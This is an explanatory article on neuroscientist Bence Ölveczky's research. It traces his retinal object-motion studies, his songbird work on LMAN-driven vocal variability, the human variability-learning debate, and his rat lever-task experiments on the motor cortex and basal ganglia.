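# Bence Ölveczky: from retina and songbird research to motor learning in rats and the virtual rodent

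## Early training and the retina's detection of moving objects, 1996–2004

Bence Ölveczky is a neuroscientist and professor of organismic and evolutionary biology at Harvard University. He mostly studies how the brain learns and generates motor skills, according to Harvard Medical School's *Bence Patrik Ölveczky*. Motor skills are movement patterns acquired through practice, such as a tennis serve or a rat's timed lever presses.

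A neuron, or nerve cell, fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the signal either excites the next neuron, making it more likely to fire, or inhibits it. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together do a particular job. To find out what a circuit does, researchers often disable it and watch what changes. They can make a lesion, which is permanent damage to a brain region, or silence chosen neurons, which blocks their activity for minutes or weeks without destroying them.

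Ölveczky's later work on movement mainly concerns a few brain regions. The motor cortex is the part of the mammalian brain's outer layer most closely tied to voluntary movement. Evolutionarily older movement circuits lie beneath the cortex, in the brainstem and in the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in reward, learning and movement. The striatum, the main input station of the basal ganglia, receives signals from the cortex and from the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain.

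### Engineering and diffusion

*Bence Ölveczky, Ph.D*, a profile from the Simons Foundation Autism Research Initiative (SFARI), describes him as a mechanical engineer by training with a Harvard PhD in neuroscience. His curriculum vitae, the Ölveczky Lab's *Bence P. Ölveczky, Ph.D*, lists a master's degree in mechanical engineering from the Technical University of Budapest (1994), another in biomedical engineering from Imperial College (1996), and a doctorate in neuroscience and medical engineering/medical physics from Harvard and MIT (2003). After his first master's degree, he worked for two years as a freelance art critic. He returned to science because he was curious about how people perceive the world and why art affects them, according to Benefunder's *Understanding how the brain generates motor skills*.

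His first research post, in 1996–97, was as an assistant to Alan Verkman at the University of California, San Francisco, where the work was largely physics applied to cells. Mitochondria, the compartments where cells convert energy from food, are so full of protein that biologists expected other molecules to move through them with difficulty. Partikian, Ölveczky and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Rapid Diffusion of Green Fluorescent Protein in the Mitochondrial Matrix*. They filled mitochondria with a glowing protein, bleached a spot 0.8 micrometres wide with a laser, and timed how quickly unbleached molecules drifted in. The glow recovered halfway in 15–19 milliseconds, so they calculated that the protein diffused only three to four times more slowly than in water. This figure depends on the mathematical model of the compartment. Dieteren (2011) used a model with a more realistic internal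 structure and found that diffusion was substantially slowed.

In *High microvascular endothelial water permeability in mouse lung* (1998), Carter, Ölveczky and colleagues measured how readily water crosses the walls of the lung's capillaries. They filled the air spaces of an intact lung with a liquid that does not mix with water, so they could measure the capillary wall separately from the other barriers. Ölveczky and Verkman also simulated the random walks of molecules around obstacles, and a different kind of random walk was central to Ölveczky's doctorate.

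### The problem of the moving eye

In 1998 Ölveczky joined the Harvard laboratory of Markus Meister, who studied the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. Its photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, intermediate neurons process those signals, and retinal ganglion cells carry the result to the brain. Meister said in the Minerva Foundation's 2005 award announcement that people had long believed the retina merely converted light into nerve signals and left most visual processing to the brain. Earlier studies had measured one or two retinal neurons at a time, whereas Meister's electrode array recorded up to 100 at once.

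The eyes move even when a person stares at a fixed point. Between the large jumps that redirect the gaze, they drift, moving the image on the retina across about half a degree of visual angle at roughly half a degree per second. This drift is useful because an image held perfectly still on the retina fades from perception within a tenth of a second. But it also moves the images of stationary objects across the retina, so neurons that responded to any motion would respond to the whole scene. People still notice at once when an object moves on its own, even if it moves much less than the drift moves the whole image.

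A moving object stands out because its patch of the image follows a different path from the surroundings. Other researchers had found neurons in the visual cortex and midbrain that were sensitive to this difference. In May 2003, Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister argued in *Segregation of object and background motion in the retina* that the visual system probably separates object from background earlier, before signals from the two eyes merge, because the two eyes drift differently.

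They took retinas from rabbits and larval tiger salamanders, laid pieces 6–8 millimetres across on an electrode array and projected striped patterns onto them. A striped disc 800 micrometres wide represented the object, and more stripes filled the background. The disc covered the centre of the recorded cell's receptive field, the area of retina where light affects that cell. Every 15 milliseconds the stripes moved 6.7 micrometres one way or the other at random, to imitate the eye's drift. In one condition the object and background followed the same random path, as when a drifting eye looks at a motionless scene. In the other they followed different paths, as when something in the scene moves as well. The disc's stripes moved identically in both conditions, so any difference in firing had to come from the background.

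Certain ganglion cells fired vigorously when the paths differed and fell almost silent when they matched. Ölveczky and colleagues named them object-motion-sensitive cells. The salamander sample included 41 Fast OFF cells, the main object-motion-sensitive type, which respond to darkening. In the rabbit, several cell types were object-motion-sensitive, while others responded with little or no difference between the two conditions. In later salamander recordings, reported in *Retinal Adaptation to Object Motion*, Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister (2007) found that firing rose about 80-fold on average across 41 cells when the motion switched from matched to unmatched, with a range from 7-fold to 435-fold.

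The 2003 experiments ruled out the simpler explanation that movement in the surroundings always suppresses these cells. The background moved just as much in both conditions, and a blank grey background produced nearly the same firing as one that moved separately. The visual pattern also mattered little. Swapping the black and white stripes barely changed the timing of the spikes, and changing the stripe width had little effect on it until the pattern became very fine (a period below about 40 micrometres).

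To learn what a whole population of such cells would signal, the team then showed salamander retinas two discs moving along different paths over a moving background, and mapped the firing of Fast OFF cells at more than 200 positions relative to the display. Firing was high within the discs and low in the background. Cells covering the same disc also fired in synchrony, while cells covering different discs did not, so synchrony could in principle mark which parts of an image belong together. Recordings from an isolated retina cannot show whether the brain uses synchrony this way.

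### How the circuit cancels shared motion

The 2003 paper included a model of the circuit. Testing it required recording from the neurons between the photoreceptors and ganglion cells. Those results appeared after Ölveczky had moved to Michale Fee's songbird laboratory at MIT in 2004. In *A Retinal Circuit That Computes Object Motion*, Baccus, Ölveczky and colleagues (2008) inserted fine electrodes into individual cells of the salamander retina while recording the ganglion cells' spikes with the array.

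The signal starts with bipolar cells, which carry information from the photoreceptors towards the ganglion cells. Each bipolar cell covers a patch 50–150 micrometres wide, much smaller than the centre of a ganglion cell's receptive field, which is about 400 micrometres wide. A bipolar cell's voltage rises when a dark bar moves into its patch and falls when a bright one does. Its output synapse transmits the rises and largely blocks the falls, which is known as rectification. The ganglion cell adds up the output of at least 20 bipolar cells at different positions. Whichever way the stripes jump, a dark bar moves into some of their patches, so the sum depends on the image's motion and hardly at all on its pattern. Because the eye's path is jerky and the synapses have a high threshold, the excitation arrives as occasional short pulses, typically when the image speeds up after moving slowly.

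Motion in the background drives a second set of neurons, the polyaxonal amacrine cells. These also collect rectified signals from bipolar cells, so the same kind of movement triggers them, but their output is inhibitory and travels along fibres that run for millimetres across the retina. When object and background move together, the inhibitory pulses reach the ganglion cell's input at the same time as the excitatory ones and cancel them, but when the two move separately, most inhibitory pulses arrive when there is no excitation to cancel. In 2003 Ölveczky and colleagues tested this by moving both regions along the same path with a delay between them. Background motion suppressed the ganglion cell's response only when the delay fell within a window about 100 milliseconds wide.

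Baccus and colleagues wrote the interaction as a division:

g(t) = Σ N( b(t) / (1 + α·a(t)) )

Here b(t) is the response of one bipolar cell, a(t) is the amacrine signal on a scale from 0 to 1, and N is the rectifying step. The sum runs over the bipolar cells that feed the ganglion cell, whose voltage is g(t). The best fit gave α = 1.04, so full inhibition shrinks each bipolar signal to 1/2.04, or about 0.49, of its original size. In direct measurements, matched motion similarly cut the ganglion cell's voltage swings to about half. This reduction stops nearly all spikes because a neuron fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold.

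In an example with invented numbers, three excitatory pulses of strength 1 reach a ganglion cell. The cell fires if a pulse exceeds 0.7, and an inhibitory signal halves any pulse that occurs within 50 milliseconds of it.

| Excitatory pulse | Inhibition, matched motion | Result | Inhibition, separate motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 0.5, silent | 230 ms | 1, fires |
| 400 ms | 400 ms | 0.5, silent | 560 ms | 1, fires |
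| 750 ms | 750 ms | 0.5, silent | 760 ms | 0.5, silent |

The cell stays silent during matched motion. During separate motion, it fires twice but misses the third pulse because of a chance coincidence, which also happens occasionally in the real circuit.

Because this scheme does not calculate direction, the model predicted that the cells would also fall silent when an object and its background moved in exactly opposite directions but always at the same speed. In the 2003 experiments, they did. This is strictly speaking an error, but it rarely matters outside the laboratory, since a real object would have to speed up and slow down in step with the observer's eye. The scheme would also fail if the background moved smoothly, because steady motion does not break up into separate pulses.

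Much of the evidence that polyaxonal amacrine cells supply the inhibition is correlational. Their pulses came about 26 milliseconds before the ganglion cells' response to the same motion, and the other amacrine types that the team sampled were active at the wrong times. To test causation, the team injected current into a single polyaxonal cell. This reduced the firing of nearby object-motion-sensitive cells by 17% on average and left other ganglion cells unaffected, while current injected into a different amacrine type had no effect on the object-motion-sensitive cells. The reduction was far smaller than the near-silence caused by matched motion, but the experiment drove only one amacrine cell, whereas a moving background drives many. The evidence still lacks a test that removes only these cells and checks whether the suppression disappears. In 2003 the team had blocked most of the suppression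 with strychnine, which interferes with the inhibitory transmitter glycine, but such a drug does not target a single cell type.

In the earlier model, the inhibition responsible for the cancellation acted on the ganglion cell. In their 2008 recordings, Baccus and colleagues saw clear inhibitory dips in bipolar cells but not in ganglion cells when the background moved. They concluded that most of the inhibition acts one step earlier, on the bipolar cells' output terminals, but left open the possibility that some of it reaches the ganglion cell directly.

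### Getting used to a moving object

Ölveczky and colleagues found in 2007 that the 80-fold burst fades while the object keeps moving separately from its background. Firing fell by 58% on average, along an exponential curve with a time constant of 7.2 seconds. An average cell that peaked at 100 spikes per second would therefore slow to about 63 after 7.2 seconds and level off near 42. Recovery was slower, with a time constant of 52 seconds. One plausible benefit is that swaying leaves or rippling water gradually stop dominating the retina's output, while regions that have been still remain sensitive to new movement.

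To locate the change, the team ruled out parts of the circuit in turn. Adaptation was much the same when the background stood still, so it did not need the inhibitory surround. Recordings from polyaxonal amacrine cells showed no gradual change. The decisive experiment used stripes about as wide as one bipolar cell's patch, which jumped back and forth so that upward and downward jumps excited different sets of bipolar cells. The background jumped in time with only the downward jumps for 50 seconds, then with only the upward ones. The switch did not change the total amount of motion separate from the background that reached the ganglion cell, but it freed a set of bipolar cells to transmit after inhibition had been holding them back. The ganglion cell's firing doubled, then declined over about five seconds.

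The adaptation must therefore arise largely before the ganglion cell adds up its inputs. The most likely cause is that bipolar terminals release less transmitter with repeated use, then recover while inhibition keeps them quiet. The review *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* instead attributes the effect to the way ganglion cells adjust their sensitivity to contrast. The striped experiment is evidence against that explanation if the adjustment happens within the ganglion cell itself, but part of contrast adaptation may also come from reduced transmitter release at bipolar terminals. The team had not recorded from the terminals directly and acknowledged that it might have missed a special type of bipolar cell.

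Later work in mice supports the principle of timed cancellation but shows that the cells involved can differ. In *Inhibitory Control of Feature Selectivity in an Object Motion Sensitive Circuit* (2017), researchers silenced one genetically identified amacrine type and found that its inhibition is timed to cancel responses to motion of the whole image while sparing responses to local motion. *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion* (2015) showed that mice also have an amacrine cell that excites its targets and detects object motion before the ganglion cell does. The salamander circuit has no known counterpart. The evidence that humans have cells sensitive to object motion is still indirect. Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister thought such cells probable because primate retinas contain similar components, and suggested that they might explain the Ouchi illusion, a printed pattern in which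 a motionless disc seems to float, but they presented no primate recordings to support either suggestion.

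## Songbirds and the role of variability in learning, 2004–2014

Ölveczky was a Junior Fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows from 2004 to 2007, according to the Ölveczky Lab's *Bence P Ölveczky*. He spent the fellowship working at MIT with Michale Fee, who studies birdsong to learn how the brain produces complex sequences of movement, according to the McGovern Institute's *Michale Fee*.

### How a zebra finch learns to sing

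A young male zebra finch learns his song by copying an adult tutor, often his father. He listens to the song and memorises it, then starts to practise. His early attempts vary widely. He compares his own singing with the song he remembers, and by about 90 days of age he has settled on a stable copy. Ölveczky compares this process to the way people learn many motor skills (Harvard University, *Bence P. Ölveczky*).

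The finch suits research on motor learning because it practises one short sequence hundreds of times an hour, and a microphone captures every attempt. *Song Practice Promotes Acute Vocal Variability at a Key Stage* (2010) points out that the finch's brain also has distinct regions devoted to song, which are much easier to identify than the human regions for speech.

These regions form two pathways. The motor pathway produces the song. It begins in HVC (the letters are the region's full name), where neurons fire at particular moments in the song. HVC excites RA, the bird's counterpart of the motor cortex, and RA drives the brainstem neurons that control the vocal and breathing muscles. The anterior forebrain pathway is a longer route from HVC to RA. It passes through Area X, part of the basal ganglia, then the thalamus, and then LMAN, a cortex-like region that sends signals to RA.

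Earlier researchers had found that lesions in the anterior forebrain pathway severely impair learning in young birds but have little short-term effect on an adult's song, so they knew that the pathway helped with learning but not how. One proposal was that it compares the bird's voice with the memorised song and sends corrections. However, LMAN neurons in adult birds fired no differently when experimenters distorted what the birds heard of their own singing. *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee, 2005) tested another proposal, that LMAN makes the young bird's song vary.

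### Silencing LMAN

The team injected 30 nanolitres of tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing, into LMAN on both sides of the brain in seven juvenile finches. The birds usually started singing again 0.5–1.5 hours later. All of them immediately sang more consistently, and the effect was strongest in the youngest, at about 55 days old. The variability returned by the next day.

To measure the change, the team used software that compares two recordings of a syllable, the basic unit of the song, and gives a similarity score S from 0 to 100. The score reflects pitch and several other acoustic features. Syllables from unrelated birds scored 50 on average, so the team rescaled similarity into a variability score:

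V = (100 − S) / (100 − 50)

V is 0 for identical syllables and 1 for syllables as different as those of two unrelated birds. Each measurement averaged all 45 possible pairs among ten consecutive renditions of a syllable. Silencing LMAN lowered V from 0.46 to 0.26 across 25 syllables from six birds, equivalent to a rise in similarity from 77 to 87, and every syllable became less variable. The juveniles then sang more consistently than adults singing alone. The drop removed 75% of the difference in variability between juvenile song and the song that adults direct at females, which is the most consistent kind.

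Because tetrodotoxin also blocks signals in fibres passing through a region, the team repeated the test in two birds with muscimol, which inhibits neurons but spares those fibres. Variability fell by a similar amount and recovered sooner, as expected from a shorter-acting drug. Tetrodotoxin injected into a neighbouring region 1.25 millimetres away had no significant effect. Tetrodotoxin did partly affect the tissue immediately around LMAN, so Ölveczky and colleagues could not exclude an indirect contribution from there.

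Permanent LMAN lesions were already known to make juvenile song rigid too early. But lesioned birds often took days to sing again, and by then the connections in RA had changed, which could also have caused the rigidity. Tetrodotoxin took effect within about an hour, which suggested that the cause was the loss of LMAN's moment-to-moment signals.

Silencing LMAN also made the order of syllables about as consistent as in adult song, though this effect may depend on the species. In Bengalese finches, inhibiting LMAN or Area X made the birds repeat syllables for longer but only weakly affected which syllable they sang next (Fujimoto and Hasegawa, 2023, *Reversible inhibition of the basal ganglia prolongs repetitive vocalization*).

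### What the neurons were doing

If LMAN drives the variation, its neurons should fire differently each time the bird sings. The team recorded 29 LMAN neurons in three singing juveniles and confirmed that 17 of them sent fibres to RA. Those 17 fired about 39 spikes per second during song, up from 12 at rest. Their firing pattern changed with every rendition, and the average correlation between renditions was 0.054, compared with 0.90 for motor-pathway neurons in adult birds. In 13 of the 17 neurons, however, the firing was slightly more tied to the song than when the team shifted the spikes randomly in time, so it was not completely random.

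The team then blocked LMAN's signals to RA with a drug that acts on NMDA receptors. LMAN excites RA almost entirely through these receptors, while HVC also uses a second type. The drug lowered V from 0.47 to 0.31 in four birds and left the average sound of the syllables essentially unchanged. Because the drug also weakens part of HVC's input, this experiment could not rule out that LMAN somehow regulates randomness that arises within the motor pathway itself.

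### Exploration or noise?

Ölveczky and colleagues interpreted the results through reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries different actions and repeats those that turn out well. A learner that always does the same thing cannot discover anything better. On this view, a brain circuit adds variability to movements so that the animal can learn by trial and error.

Synapses, neurons and muscles all behave somewhat randomly, and many theories of movement assume that the brain tries to limit the effects of this noise. Noise or immaturity in the motor pathway does not seem to fully explain why juvenile song varies, because silencing LMAN, a region outside that pathway, made the song much more precise. Recordings by Ölveczky and coworkers supported this in 2011, when they found that individual RA neurons also fired much more consistently once LMAN was silent (reviewed in Dhawale, Smith and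 Ölveczky, 2017, *The Role of Variability in Motor Learning*). Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, raised and lowered activity in the cortical and basal ganglia parts of the circuit separately, and found that the two parts had nearly opposite effects on the song.

Dhawale and colleagues describe two other experiments that provided evidence that birds learn from the variability this circuit adds. In 2007 Tumer and Brainard played a loud burst of noise whenever an adult songbird sang a syllable at certain pitches, and the bird gradually moved its pitch away from them. Even the small differences between renditions of a well-practised song were therefore enough to learn from. In 2009 Andalman and Fee found that LMAN pushes the pitch in the direction that avoids the noise, and that the motor pathway later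 absorbs the change. LMAN thus does more than add random variation, which fits the faint regularity in the 2005 recordings.

Noise may still explain some of the variability in adult song, since LMAN accounts for only about half of it. Charlesworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the anterior forebrain pathway can also learn from variation that arises elsewhere. Variation that begins as noise can therefore serve as exploration if the learning circuit receives information about it.

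Exploration also has to decrease as the song improves. In Ölveczky's laboratory, Garst-Orozco and colleagues found that some connections from HVC to RA grow stronger during learning and others disappear, so LMAN's variable signals have less influence. The total strength of the inputs from HVC and LMAN to RA does not change. Adult birds can also reduce variability temporarily. When a male sings to a female, his LMAN neurons fire more regularly and his song becomes more precise.

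### Learning what to sing and when to sing it

Ölveczky joined the Harvard faculty in 2007 and continued the songbird work there. Ali, Otchy and colleagues (2013), in *The Basal Ganglia Is Necessary for Learning Spectral, but Not Temporal, Features*, asked whether one circuit learns both the sound of a syllable and its timing. They adapted the noise-burst method to train each separately. In some sessions they played the noise when a syllable's pitch was above or below a threshold, and in others when a chosen segment of song was too long or too short.

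Adult finches learned both tasks, changing pitch by an average of 22.6 hertz a day and duration by 3.4 milliseconds a day. Changing one did not affect the other. The team then made lesions in different groups of birds and compared learning rates before and after.

| Region lesioned | Pitch learning, Hz per day | Timing learning, ms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Area X | 32.4 before, 4.5 after | 3.9 before, 3.3 after |
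| LMAN | 13.3 before, 0.7 after | 2.8 before, 0.9 after |
| MMAN | not reported | 3.4 before, 3.0 after |

After lesions of Area X, the birds could barely learn pitch but learned timing about as well as before. The lesions did not change the variability of either, so Area X must contribute something other than variation, probably the signal that indicates which variants to favour. LMAN lesions also stopped pitch learning but only slowed timing learning, by 61% on average, and they reduced variability in timing by 38%. Ali and colleagues concluded that LMAN supplies some of the variation that another circuit uses to improve timing.

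They looked for that other circuit in a second basal ganglia loop, which reaches HVC through a region called MMAN. Lesions there made no significant difference, although the team tested only three birds. They also recorded from HVC and found that when a bird learned to lengthen or shorten a segment, HVC's activity during that segment stretched or shrank to match. Pitch training produced no such change. HVC is therefore a plausible place for timing to be learned, but the experiments did not identify the signal that adjusts its clock.

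Adults that change a finished song to avoid noise may not learn in the same way as juveniles that copy a tutor. As a partial check, the team stopped the noise and let the birds drift back to their original songs, a return that presumably relies on the memory of the tutor. Area X lesions cut the recovery of pitch from 15.3 to 1.6 hertz a day but did not slow the recovery of timing. *Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias* (2020) also supports the result for pitch. Researchers gave deaf finches a substitute signal linked to the pitch of their song, and none of the five birds with Area X lesions changed pitch more than deaf controls did.

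### Does variability predict how fast people learn?

Howard Wu, Ölveczky, Maurice Smith and colleagues applied the idea to human movement in 2014. If variability is exploration, people whose movements naturally vary more in a useful direction should learn faster.

Twenty people made rapid 20-centimetre reaches while trying to trace a curve on a screen, without seeing the path of their hand. After 250 reaches, they began to receive a score after each one, based on how closely the path matched a different curve, which they never saw. The researchers used the earlier reaches to calculate each person's task-relevant variability, which is how much their path already varied in the direction of the hidden curve.

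Task-relevant variability predicted early learning with a correlation of 0.75, or 0.61 without the most variable person, who also learned fastest. A second experiment with 61 people used two hidden curves. People learned faster when the curve matched a direction in which their reaches already varied more, and total variability did not explain the difference between the curves. In a third experiment, 40 people learned to resist a force that pushed the hand sideways in proportion to its speed. Such learning usually relies on correcting errors rather than on trying things out, but task-relevant variability still predicted the initial learning rate, with a correlation of 0.46.

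The main challenge came from He, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*. They simulated a learner that corrects its errors as well as its information allows. When the simulated body or surroundings changed more from trial to trial, variability and learning speed both increased. When feedback became less reliable, variability also increased but learning slowed, because each error carried less information. Whether greater variability accompanies faster or slower learning should therefore depend on the source of the variability.

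Their experiments with people gave similarly mixed results. They shifted the dot that showed where a reach had ended and measured how much of the shift people corrected on the next attempt. People corrected less in a direction where their reaches scattered more (7.2% with 4.0 millimetres of scatter, compared with 11.3% with 2.7). When people reached farther, scatter increased from 1.9 to 3.1 millimetres, but corrections also increased, from 7.1% to 10.0%. Two other comparisons showed no significant difference in learning. They also pooled five published data sets covering 132 people and found a correlation of −0.058 between variability and learning, effectively zero.

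This is strong evidence against a general rule for learning from errors, especially since three of the five data sets used the same kind of sideways force as Wu's third experiment. It doesn't cover learning from a score, where the 2014 effect was largest. Dhawale and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the conflict, which they acknowledged still needed a rigorous test. People in He's experiments could see their errors during the baseline period and correct slow drifts in their planning, so the remaining variability may have come mostly from the muscles, and variability of that kind is harder to learn from.

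Studies of reward-based learning have also not settled whether people with more variable movements learn faster. In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* (2017), researchers found that people with noisier movements learned much more slowly. They suggested that their result might differ from Wu's because Wu's participants had a visible curve to follow and theirs did not. In *Minimizing endpoint variability through reinforcement learning during reaching movements* (2017), baseline variability in the wrist did not significantly predict learning. By contrast, *Can moving in a redundant workspace accelerate motor adaptation?* (2022) cites work by Singh and colleagues in which people whose joint angles varied more adapted faster.

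Part of the difficulty is that a single measure of variability mixes exploration with noise. In *Quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning*, van Mastrigt, Smeets and van der Kooij (2020) tried to separate the two by comparing how much people changed a movement after success and after failure. People changed it more after failure, which suggests that they add exploration when they need it, regardless of what their baseline variability predicts.

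The newest results again differ by task. In *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* (2026), people whose first five attempts were more variable learned faster in a curling game (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation in a reaching task was not significant (0.21). Those attempts came after the task had changed, so some of the variability was early learning. Adjusting for early improvement reduced the curling correlation to 0.64.

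None of these correlations shows whether variability causes faster learning. Highly variable people may, for instance, start out worse and have more room to improve. To avoid that problem, *The online and offline effects of changing movement timing variability during training* (2022) instructed some people to vary their timing while practising a sequence of finger movements. That group improved relatively little, but the instruction also changed the task, and everyone in the group followed the same imposed timing instead of exploring their own variations.

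## How rats learn and perform motor skills: the Harvard laboratory, 2007–2026

Ölveczky joined Harvard's Department of Organismic and Evolutionary Biology as an assistant professor in 2007. He became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2016, and his lab announced his tenure that May. Rats gradually replaced songbirds as the group's main subject. According to Harvard University's *Bence Olveczky, PhD*, a songbird specialises in one vocal sequence early in life, whereas mammals can learn a huge variety of seemingly arbitrary movements.

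### Why rats, and how to train them

*Motoring ahead with rodents* (Ölveczky, 2011) argued for using rodents to study motor learning. Most research on complex learned movements had used monkeys, because their cortex is organised like the human one. It had concentrated on how cortical neurons represent movements the animal already knows well. In rodents, researchers could use genetic tools to measure and alter particular types of neuron. Rodents also share the basic mammalian layout, in which the motor cortex sends signals down to the brainstem and spinal cord while other pathways loop through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. Rats are bigger and stronger than mice, so they can carry heavier recording equipment, and they had learned better than mice in comparative studies. However, rodents lack some of the cortical specialisations behind primates' skilled use of their hands.

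In the review, Ölveczky also complained that rodent researchers used too many different tasks, from balancing on a turning rod to reaching for uncooked pasta. Songbird researchers all studied the same behaviour, so their results built on one another. He suggested settling on a few good tasks and favoured sequences of simple actions such as lever presses, which a machine can train rats to perform.

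In his laboratory a computer runs the training. It registers each press, releases water when the rat meets the current rule, and tightens the rule as the rat improves, so many rats can practise for months without an experimenter watching. The group later added a system that records the spikes of many neurons around the clock for months. Ashesh Dhawale, then a postdoctoral researcher there, described it in a talk at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. The electrodes are bundles of four fine wires. A spike has a slightly different size on each wire, so software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. Continuous recording is useful because a skill takes weeks to form, and a single session records only one stage of it.

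### The timed lever task

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues used automated training to teach rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. At first a wide range of intervals earned the reward, but the range then narrowed around the target. After a failed attempt, the rat had to leave the lever alone for 1.2 seconds.

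The laboratory considered the task learned when a rat's average interval was within 10% of the target (630–770 milliseconds) and its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was below 0.25. A rat that averaged 700 milliseconds therefore had to keep its standard deviation below 175 milliseconds. Learning took 10,000 to 15,000 trials, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit*.

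Each rat filled the interval with its own routine. One might scratch the wall between presses, while another moved its paw like a DJ spinning a record. Ölveczky assumed that the rats did not know they were doing a timing task and had just found a series of movements that earned water. With practice, each rat's routine became almost identical from one trial to the next. The routines required little dexterity. The team intended this because earlier studies had often failed to separate the motor cortex's role in fine paw control from its role in learning a sequence.

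The team then made lesions in the motor cortex of trained rats, first on one side of the brain and later on the other. Contrary to the team's expectations, the rats performed their old routines on their first day back at the lever after a ten-day break, each in the same individual form as before. Only one of 11 rats showed a significant effect, according to the slides of Ölveczky's lecture *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (2015).

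By contrast, rats lesioned before training never learned the task. The lecture compares 11 such rats with 15 intact ones. The lesioned rats pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing stayed variable through months of training. In 2011 Ölveczky had pointed out that rodents without a motor cortex can still learn some new movement sequences, with subtle deficits, so whether they need it probably depends on what they have to learn. His laboratory later found that the primary and secondary motor cortex can partly compensate for each other in learning this task.

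### The motor cortex as tutor

Ölveczky's explanation is that the motor cortex acts as a tutor, helping subcortical circuits acquire the movement until they can produce it reliably without the cortex. He linked this to evolution. Lizards move very capably without a cortex, so the first mammals already had good but inflexible movement circuits. A cortex that could reprogram those circuits would not have had to replace them, and it would be free for other work once a routine became automatic.

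The lesions support only part of this idea. They show that learning requires the motor cortex and performance does not, but they do not show what the cortex contributes. It might send instructions about which movements to make, or it might only keep other circuits in a state in which they can learn, in which case "tutor" would be misleading.

Another objection concerned the kind of skill being tested. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), researchers used light to switch off the cortex of mice that had learned to reach for a food pellet. The mice needed the cortex to start the reach and to carry it out, including the steps that did not require dexterity. The researchers suggested that the lever task requires a rat to learn a time interval but not the precise position of an object. They noted that the one rat Kawai's lesions had affected was also unusual in making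 precise movements towards the lever.

Ölveczky agrees that dexterous movements need the motor cortex. He told the Harvard Gazette that researchers, himself included, had generalised from studies of fine movements to skills of every kind. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reviews older experiments that support the distinction between fine movements and other skills. Lawrence and Kuypers cut the tract from the cortex to the spinal cord in monkeys. The monkeys recovered most of their movements but could no longer pinch food between their fingers, and clasped it clumsily instead.

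The same review gives a reason not to assume from the rat results that people could perform a practised routine without their motor cortex. Damage to the human motor cortex often causes lasting weakness or paralysis. In humans and monkeys, some cortical fibres connect directly to the spinal neurons that drive the muscles, while in rats these fibres mostly end on other cells.

### Brief silencing and permanent damage

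The mouse experiment also differed from Kawai's in that it switched the cortex off temporarily instead of destroying it. Ölveczky's group discovered by accident that this difference mattered. When the researchers injected rats with muscimol, the drug that had briefly silenced LMAN in the songbird work, the rats could no longer do the lever task. During one injection Ölveczky damaged a rat's motor cortex, and then decided to destroy the area completely with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, without having practised in between, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*.

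Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) followed this up in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. Performance fell sharply and the paw movements lost their pattern, although the drug reached a much smaller volume of brain than Kawai's lesions removed. In five other rats, they used light to excite motor cortex neurons during the task. Pulses of 50 milliseconds and one second both disrupted the skill, even though the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

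They propose that subcortical circuits normally receive a steady stream of signals from the motor cortex. If these signals suddenly stop or change, the circuits malfunction for a while, even if the skill does not depend on the information the signals carry. After a permanent lesion, the circuits have time to adjust.

The team tested this in zebra finches, whose song circuit is understood in much more detail. A region called Nif excites HVC, which sets the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. But when the team silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, their song broke down within about 20 minutes into something like a young bird's first babbling.

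To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds with the most complete lesions, HVC's resting activity dropped immediately and recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. Some of the early songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song had returned to its old pattern by the third. Birds with more damage to Nif showed a larger initial change in HVC.

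A computer model showed how this could work. In the model, HVC was a chain of neuron groups, each exciting the next, with additional excitation from Nif. Without Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity slowed or died out partway along the chain. When the model neurons gradually lowered their thresholds in response to their own inactivity, activity reached the end of the chain again.

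If briefly silencing a brain region disrupts a behaviour, that does not prove the region controls it. Richard Mooney, a songbird researcher at Duke University, told Scientific American that scientists should be especially careful when using brief manipulations to map unfamiliar circuits. Permanent lesions can instead hide a region's role. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains, an animal may recover because the region was never directly involved or because another region has taken over. Otchy's rats recovered without practice, so they had not relearned the skill, and in the finches HVC itself regained its original activity. The team had no comparable recordings from rats, and nobody had yet worked out the rats' circuit for the lever task.

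This also affects the mouse result. Rats with permanent motor cortex lesions remain worse at grasping, so the conclusion about dexterity does not depend on brief silencing. The claim that simpler parts of the reach need the cortex is less certain.

### Finding the circuit that performs the skill

If the motor cortex doesn't produce the learned routine, some other circuit must. In *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills* (2021), Dhawale and colleagues looked for that circuit in the basal ganglia. They recorded from the sensorimotor striatum, the part of the striatum whose cortical input comes mainly from the movement and touch areas. Its neurons tracked the details of the learned movement throughout the sequence, and continued to do so without input from the motor cortex. Many researchers had thought that the basal ganglia select actions or set how vigorously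 they are performed, and that other circuits control the details of the movement.

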